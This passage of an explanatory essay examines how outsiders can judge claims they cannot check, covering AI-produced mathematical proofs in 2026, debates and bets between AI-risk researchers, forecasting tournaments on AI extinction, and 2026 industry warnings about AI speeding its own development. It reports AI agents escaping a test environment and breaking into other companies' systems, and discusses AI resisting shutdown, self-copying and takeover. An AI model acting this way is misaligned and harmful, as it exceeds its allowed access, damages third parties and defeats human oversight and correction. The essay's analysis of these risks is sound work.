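An outsider can give LANA's result more weight than another statement from a known critic. LANA's leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book that presented IUT favourably, and its members are still talking to Mochizuki. Suppose such a group had a 20% chance of still being unable to follow the step after nearly three years if the step were sound, and a 90% chance if it had a gap. Then the result in the interim report is 4.5 times as likely if the step has a gap as if it is sound. The 20% is a guess, and someone who thinks IUT is exceptionally hard to learn would put it higher.

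As formalisation gets easier, continued failure to formalise Mochizuki's proof will be stronger evidence against it. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI system formalised it in 11 days in 2026. But somebody first has to explain the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof clearly enough to write it down. If a person or a machine proves abc by another route, mathematicians will know that the conjecture is true but still won't know whether Mochizuki had proved it.

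### The manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026

AI systems have begun to produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026 the American company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company therefore published one family of results for about every eleven problems, a rate that matters to anyone judging the model's record.

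About 42% of the main results had a formal Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 of the 372, and the other 216 or so depended on written arguments that the kernel had not checked. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they include only problems found within a day, so 2% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate.

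The claimed results were major. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s, and a proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group didn't endorse the results. Public confirmation of individual manuscripts has been patchy. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later said he had condensed the 49-page argument for the weak Riemann result to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

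A computer can check a Lean proof without checking the argument in the paper published beside it. In September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down and give infinite speeds. Mathematicians ran its Lean code through their own checkers, and it passed. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code and the paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Mathematicians have also disputed whether the theorem answers the original prize question, and Lean's kernel can't check that.

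Later that October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders could not read the proof or check it, so they could judge the claim only by OpenAI's word and its record on earlier problems.

### A theorem that nobody yet understands

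On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper with the full argument. Reading the code at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

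The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Buzzard's first question was easy to answer as well, because the statement was already in Mathlib, is one line long and was not written by Alpöge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the project on an isolated machine, got an identical file, and put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

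Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, since its shares had begun trading the day before. That would normally be a good reason for an outsider to be cautious, but it hardly matters here because people with no connection to the company could run the checks themselves, and dozens did. They didn't have to rely on Alpöge's track record either. The proof also confirmed one of OpenAI's October claims, the weak form of the hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows at once if the relevant zeros all have real part 1/2. It doesn't show that OpenAI's own argument for the claim was correct.

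Knowing that the hypothesis is true is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it, and they can now drop that assumption. A programmer who uses one of those theorems doesn't need to know why the zeros lie where they do.

Mathematicians usually want more than that. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. People who work out a proof themselves learn which steps matter, which are routine and why other approaches fail. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Mathematicians use this knowledge to simplify arguments or adapt them to other problems, and they can't get it from a message that the code compiled. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument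 before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't treat a computer check as enough either. According to Techno-Science's *Uma IA resolve a hipótese de Riemann* (2026), the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Work on explaining the proof has started. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic cut the code to about 76,000 lines within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide for people who don't program. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still referred readers to the code for a central part of the argument.

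## The dispute over AI risk: arguments, a bet and a forecasting tournament

A computer can check a proof that nobody understands, but not an argument about what future machines will do. Some researchers think that AI systems much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Others, with similar training and the same facts, think this very unlikely. If the pessimists are right, waiting to find out would mean learning the answer too late, so an outsider has to go by the arguments, by smaller predictions and by who has been right so far.

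### Yudkowsky's theory and Ngo's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about this danger since the 2000s. In September 2021 he debated it in online chats with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI who also worried about AI but was much less pessimistic. They spent much of the published chats discussing how anyone could know such things.

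Yudkowsky's case starts from expected utility, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent gives each possible outcome a value u and a probability p, then picks the action with the highest total of

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Someone can exploit an agent whose preferences don't fit this rule. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can repeat the same three swaps forever, collecting a penny each time.

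Yudkowsky thinks anything good enough at solving new problems will weigh outcomes in roughly this way and steer towards the ones it values. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains later got people to the Moon. A machine strongly pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend would have reason to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky therefore expects most plans for powerful but harmless AI to fail, even before he has found the particular flaw, much as a physicist expects a design for a perpetual motion machine to fail.

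He struggled to pass this on. To grasp utility as he did, he told Ngo, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe." One exercise might be to take a few dozen agents whose choices seem to break the rule and find a series of trades that would drain money from each. He had learned much of what he knew by applying simple generalisations to cases they didn't obviously cover, and he said that trying to convey this source of his knowledge "feels doomed". Seeing how the rule applies to a human instinct or an unbuilt machine is a tacit skill, which is easy to overlook because the rule fits on one line.

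Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions were so basic that people already believed them, for example that people prefer some things to others and do what they expect will get them what they prefer. Ngo replied that deep theories usually also explain things in unexpected areas, and that people have often overestimated how strongly familiar facts support an elegant theory. Yudkowsky said there were only two major cases to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would be relying on some other untested theory without admitting it. He also thought critics were selective about which theories they asked to show successful predictions. Ngo had recommended an essay on how fast AI would advance that, in Yudkowsky's view, did even worse at explaining known facts.

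Yudkowsky is right that a known fact can support a theory, since its likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when people learned it. Outsiders still have good reason to care about the timing, because a person who already knows the answer can often find a way to derive it from a false theory. Yudkowsky made this point in an earlier essay, where he described the demand for advance predictions as a custom that stops people from cheating.

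A more serious weakness of his examples is that Ngo also believes people want things and pursue them. A fact that both sides expect equally isn't evidence for one side over the other, however well one side's theory explains it. They disagreed about whether AI systems would pursue goals in this dangerous way before people had learned to control them, and none of the examples tested that.

Yudkowsky's record was hard to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI could advance very quickly by improving its own design. By 2021 companies had made AI far more capable by training large neural networks with more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument about self-improvement still held for more advanced systems, and that his mistake was failing to see that something simpler could work first. Ngo replied that the original argument relied on a false, unstated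 premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. A scorer could mark Yudkowsky down for missing the method or credit him with expecting faster progress than Hanson did.

Some of his 2021 forecasts were also hard to score. He said he wouldn't be surprised to see online anime companions holding impressively humanlike conversations, and several companies now sell them. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but in a later note he changed "expect" to wording such as "would not be the least bit surprised if". The original forecast looks wrong, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The revised one can hardly be wrong, because it says only that he wouldn't be surprised. He worded the forecast about companions the same way, so he deserves little credit for it.

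In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky granted that its abilities were some evidence for a rival view held by Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction" about the model. He gave this credit even though he didn't think a theory needed to make advance predictions.

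### Shimi's defence and the "trust me" objection

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, was so annoyed by Yudkowsky's side of the debate that he caught himself treating his annoyance as proof that Yudkowsky was wrong. He went back through 13 years of Yudkowsky's writing and published the most favourable interpretation he could find, much of it in quotations.

Shimi describes "deep knowledge" as a causal explanation simple enough that someone who had forgotten the known results could work them out again. In Shimi's restaurant example, a diner who has enjoyed the same dish on 20 visits can expect to enjoy it again if nothing in the kitchen changes, but a diner who knows that the dish depends on one cook's seasoning can also predict what will happen when the cook leaves. Deep knowledge mostly rules things out. Thermodynamics, for example, rules out perpetual motion but doesn't predict which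 engine a company will build next year. Shimi therefore thinks that asking Yudkowsky for dates and quantities partly misses the purpose of his theory.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who narrowed down the possible laws of gravity mostly by thinking about what a good law would look like. A commenter objected that Einstein had spent more than a year on a wrong approach and turned back partly because it gave the wrong motion for Mercury. Shimi replied that Einstein must already have ruled out a huge number of possibilities if a couple of measurements could pick out the right one. Both points are true, but the second is more useful to a physicist than to an outsider, who could understand the result for Mercury but not the reasoning that came before it.

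Another commenter called Yudkowsky's side of the debate "a wall of text that can be reduced to, 'Trust me.'" The commenter argued that if Einstein had announced his conclusions and said that nobody could understand them without homework he couldn't describe, listeners should have believed him only as far as his intelligence and past successes justified. Scientists publish their homework, the commenter wrote, so that other people can look for flaws in it.

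Shimi answered that Yudkowsky had published his principles at great length. He said a reader could check whether they were simple, whether known results followed from them, and whether they ruled out much when applied to a new problem. Shimi admitted this was a lot of work, but thought deciding not to do it was different from having no way to check.

That is a fair answer to a researcher who can spend a few months on it. Anyone else will have trouble with the last step, judging whether the principles have ruled out the right things, because nobody has yet built the machines in question. Most people who reject perpetual motion can't derive the laws of thermodynamics either, but they know that inventors have tried for centuries and that none of the machines worked. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference, telling Ngo that if this were thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody could build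 the thing, and there would be no debate.

A reader sympathetic to Yudkowsky argued that people with a good record and strong intuitions should trust those intuitions and assume they aren't crackpots. Ngo agreed for the person with the theory, but he was asking what observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate the intuitions. He wrote that if observers accepted this theory without seeing strong evidence for it, they would have to accept equally grand theories linking AI to capitalism or symbolic logic.

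John Wentworth, a researcher who shares some of Yudkowsky's outlook, did make a prediction in advance. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, but doing both at once wastes energy. Wentworth predicted that, at any given moment, a biologist could assign a value to every chemical in a bacterium's metabolism so that the cell suppressed any reaction whose ingredients were worth more than its products. He hadn't seen any experiments on this. A success would be good evidence that utility theory describes cells, but someone who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous could accept the result without changing their mind, because natural selection would select against waste in bacteria either way.

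### How much one's own judgement should count

An outsider who can't test the theory could instead ask what well-informed people believe. Gregory Lewis, a doctor working on biological risks, made a detailed case for this in 2017. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. Lewis argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than an equally reliable person's, and should defer almost entirely to experts who know more.

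Lewis imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still says 80% and Beatrice 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%. He argues that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, since neither has more reason than the bystander to think that Adam, rather than Beatrice, weighed the evidence correctly. If people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, averaging n guesses divides the typical error by √n, so the average of 100 people's guesses has a tenth of the typical error of a single guess.

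Averaging works less well when people have different evidence. Lewis cites a puzzle from the computer scientist Hal Finney in which two people each see one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that both are heads. Both coins are heads, so each person says 50%, and the average is also 50%. But either of them would have said 0% after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's answers, they should both be certain that both coins are heads. Similarly, if Adam and Beatrice had each started at even odds and reached 80% on separate evidence, each one's evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Combining the evidence would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

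Lewis thinks amateurs are too quick to dismiss experts as biased. Economists may have political biases, but amateurs have them too and know less economics. Even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus reminded him of venture capitalists, who have some big successes while most of their bets fail.

Lewis accepts that his view has problems. Few philosophers who study disagreement hold it, so a modest person should apparently abandon it. To avoid this, Lewis has to exempt modesty from its own rule. Also, if everyone deferred to others, nobody would discover anything. He therefore suggests that people keep two probabilities, one from their own reading of the evidence and one that allows for everyone else's, and normally report the first. Reporting the first also avoids double counting. Suppose Adam reports 80%, and Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing him and reports only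 that. A newcomer who averages the two reports gets 70%, which gives Adam too much weight.

His method is hardest to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, someone who wondered whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible could have asked specialists in explosives, who would generally have said no, or physicists on the Manhattan Project, who would have said yes. Lewis suggests seeing whether one group changes its mind after talking to the other. On AI risk, an outsider could turn to people who build AI, people who study its dangers or people with a good record of forecasting. Many of those who study the dangers chose the subject because they were already worried. Lewis describes a similar problem with philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God.

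Yudkowsky defended the opposite view in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out a few weeks after Lewis's essay. He argued that people can sometimes tell from experts' incentives that the experts are likely to be wrong. His example was the Bank of Japan, whose officials had little to gain personally from correcting a policy that was costing the country a great deal. Lewis had already partly answered this argument by pointing out that finding a fault in the experts doesn't make the critic's judgment any better. But Yudkowsky was siding with other economists, so an outsider could use his method to choose between experts without claiming to know more than all of them.

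In *Deference for Bayesians*, Halstead (2021) largely agrees with Lewis but gives a narrower reason to depart from experts. He thinks many of them rely too heavily on published studies and too little on theory and evidence from related fields. When Britain delayed second doses of Covid vaccines to give more people a first, the World Health Organization objected because the trials had tested a shorter gap. Halstead thought a sharp loss of protection was unlikely, given what scientists knew about other vaccines, and he reports that later evidence supported this view. He would defer to experts about what the studies found and treat those findings as one input among several.

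He also accused public health bodies of denying that masks worked. A reader pointed out that nearly all had recommended masks for infected people, so an outsider should find out what the experts said before overruling them. In any case, Halstead's approach is hard to use on AI risk because it needs a well-tested theory from a related field, and Ngo and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on whether there was one.

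### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, also debated Yudkowsky in 2021. He expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They looked for an event to which they would assign different probabilities and found one involving the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems.

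Christiano wrote up the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it under the normal time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. They staked no money, but Christiano said Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if he won, which amounts to doubling the odds in his favour.

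These terms still left the deadline open to dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but the Olympiad takes place in July. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that only systems built before the contest count. He also explained that his first figure had been below 4%, and that he raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

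At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a gold-level score for answers that the Olympiad's own markers had graded. Both systems solved five problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold.

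Yudkowsky had won. The likelihood ratio between the two views is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give Yudkowsky's a 67% chance of being the better one, and someone who had given it 10% should go up to 18%. The stated figures were only limits, so the ratio of 2 to 1 is a minimum. If Yudkowsky's real figure was 25% and Christiano's was 5%, the ratio would be 5 to 1.

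Christiano had much less to gain. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in his favour at the stated figures would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* worked out a play-money version in which each man started with 1,000. Christiano would have to risk 333 for a loss to leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as him. At odds of about 9 to 1, a win would put Christiano ahead by only 1,037 to 963.

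Christiano had also said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The increase would double the odds again, from 1:3 to 2:3. Stating this in advance made it harder for him to play down the result afterwards.

Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. The result would have favored a third person who said 50% by about 3 to 1 over Yudkowsky and 6 to 1 over Christiano. One reader complained that Yudkowsky should have bet on something he thought more likely than not. Another replied that someone who expects sudden jumps may give a large jump a 16% chance without thinking a smaller advance is probable. That reply defends Yudkowsky's consistency, but it also means an outsider would need to see many such bets to learn much about his theory.

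The outcome also depended on that year's problems, and Yudkowsky might have lost his bet in another year with the same AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the problems in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 there was only one hard problem, which was among the three hardest since 2000, and the AI systems failed to solve it. Epoch AI concluded that solving the other five was mainly an advance in reliability. On a normal paper, a system that solved everything except the two hard problems would score 28, which wasn't enough for gold in 2024.

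### Why rival theories agree about the near term

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because both of their views allow for a few years in which AI gets steadily better and nothing terrible happens. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years before it became powerful enough to take control. Yudkowsky expected the dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly, perhaps before AI had visibly affected economic growth. The bet gave outsiders little evidence about who was right, and even less about whether to worry, because Christiano also considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

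Ngo asked Yudkowsky what AI could not do without the world ending. Yudkowsky's example was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. That is a clear prediction, but no one could test it early enough for the answer to be useful.

Suppose one theory gives a near-term event a 60% chance and its rival gives it 55%. If the event happens, that favours the first theory by only 1.09 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the rival by 1.125 to 1. Even if the first theory is right, its lead will grow slowly, because some results will go against it. It would take about 450 independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 10 to 1 in its favour. If the theories differed on each question as much as Christiano and Yudkowsky did over the Olympiad, it would still take about 67.

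### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had helped run the Good Judgment Project, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a larger test. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and argued about them. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

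The participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's written arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. For questions about 2100, they asked participants to predict the other forecasters' answers and rewarded those who came closest. This gives participants a reason to think carefully if they expect the others to do so. But it rewards knowing other people's opinions, and the whole group can be wrong. The organisers also gave participants incentives to write persuasive explanations.

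The report, by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2023), defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counts humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survive. The first two rows below cover the AI specialists, and the last two cover experts of all kinds.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
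| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Participants exchanged millions of words over months of discussion, but the report describes "minimal convergence" between them.

Lewis's method doesn't give a clear answer here. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way whether the numbers are large or small, is about 1.1%. Before choosing between these averages, an outsider would have to decide whether the two groups deserve equal trust.

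Readers have reason to discount the forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which means many of the experts came from a community that already took AI risk seriously. The superforecasters had proved their skill mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and the superforecasters' skill may not carry over to it, just as Le Verrier's success with Neptune didn't carry over to Mercury.

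The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. That could mean that more careful thinkers were less worried, or that people with moderate views found the group easier to predict.

### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

One explanation for the deadlock was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments closely enough. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, discussed the subject and questioned one another.

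Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could describe the other's position well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

The groups then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. People who expect new evidence to move their own probability in a particular direction should move it already. Each side can still expect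 the evidence to bring the other side closer, but even the best questions would do this very little on average.

The two groups differed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon these outcomes could happen. The sceptics expected slower progress and thought people would have time to respond.

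The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Many sceptics thought that a claim as unusual as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they started from how rarely such things happen. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. NASA and Thiokol's engineers had a similar disagreement about *Challenger*, but it concerned a single launch. In the AI dispute, neither side could name a test that would settle the matter soon.

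### Scoring the near-term questions

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament questions that had resolved. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Many people's forecasts combined were more accurate than a typical individual's, as Lewis would have expected.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what had happened on four tests by mid-2025.

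| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to Christiano's. In 2022 the median expert expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. The forecasters overestimated progress on some climate technologies, including how far the cost of producing hydrogen cleanly would fall, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general.

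A reasonable estimate is that the four AI results together favour the experts by roughly 4 to 1. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent, and all four depend largely on the same fact, that language models improved faster than most people expected.

An outsider who had trusted the two groups equally would have put the risk of extinction from AI at 1.7%, the average of their medians. If the 4 to 1 ratio also applied to their judgement of this risk, the outsider should now give the experts 80% of the weight, which raises the estimate to 2.5%. Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would raise it only to 3%, the experts' own median.

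But predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting whether it will kill people. The institute found that participants who had done better on the near-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about the long-run risks.

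## Warnings from inside AI companies in 2026

In the 2022 tournament, the worried experts and the sceptics argued from much the same public facts. In 2026, the people running AI companies began to warn that AI was speeding up its own development, but most of the evidence was inside their companies. Outsiders had to judge the warning without it, knowing that one of the companies was about to sell shares.

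### Who warned whom

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

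In their open letter, employees of AI companies asked for tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

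By 12 September Amodei thought the AI industry must now slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the July incident worried him, and he feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

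Four days later Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, spoke to members of Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had investigated the July incident. Hinton thought lawmakers had "maybe a year" to act, or slightly longer, according to *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (NDTV Profit, 2026). *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) notes that the briefing was closed and left no minutes or sworn testimony, so the public knows only what people told reporters.

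Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, cited other researchers for the prediction that machines far more capable than people were only a few years away. If some of them also signed the July letter, his warning partly repeated theirs. Cotra had examined evidence from the incident herself, so her view was more useful as a separate opinion, though it attracted less attention.

### What the public benchmarks couldn't show

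In June Anthropic had already explained why outsiders would struggle to check the claim. According to its report *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, show what a model can do but can't show how much it speeds up the work of building the next one. The report called for "direct evidence from within AI companies" and included some data that had never been public before.

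In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. This is level AL4 on a scale of how far Claude has taken the work over from people. According to the index, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating.

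Relying on models' ratings is a weakness, because models may give a model too much credit. But the February share was less than 1%, which limits how large this error could have been then. If the same method had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the share would have been about 10%. The error could still have grown by August, because Claude was probably helping with many more projects, and it is harder to tell who leads a project when both sides contribute a lot. Anthropic could test this by having people who don't know the models' ratings judge a random sample of the same work, although outsiders would still have to trust the sample.

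The index also measures a share of the work, which is different from speed. Suppose Claude leads a share s of the work and finishes that part instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. If s is a share of working time, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

With s = 0.26, the factor is 1.35. To double the overall pace, people would have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast as before, which they could do because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. So the 26% is consistent with a company moving either a third faster or twice as fast.

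Anthropic's analysis found no sustained doubling in the pace of its development. A reader who saw only the jump from 1% to 26% could easily have assumed there had been one.

### METR's estimate

On 5 November METR published a more direct measurement. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers had studied data from inside Anthropic, including test results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main estimate, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

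Anthropic had also published estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that come with new models. The table sets those beside METR's. The third row comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
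| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 mainly because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The gap between "no sustained doubling" and "about twice as fast" is well within METR's margin of error, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. But someone who looked only at released models had good reason to doubt that progress had sped up much. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as arguing that the acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are counted.

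METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and estimated very tentatively that AI accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. This supports most of what Amodei had written in September, but gives less support to Hinton, who told reporters that "AI is designing better AI". Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that it made few important contributions entirely on its own.

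METR put little weight on what employees said about their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but they had answered quickly, and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the employees were right, the company could be moving only twice as fast. If people do 55% of a project 12 times as fast and the other 45% at the old speed, the project takes about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

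### What the sceptics doubted

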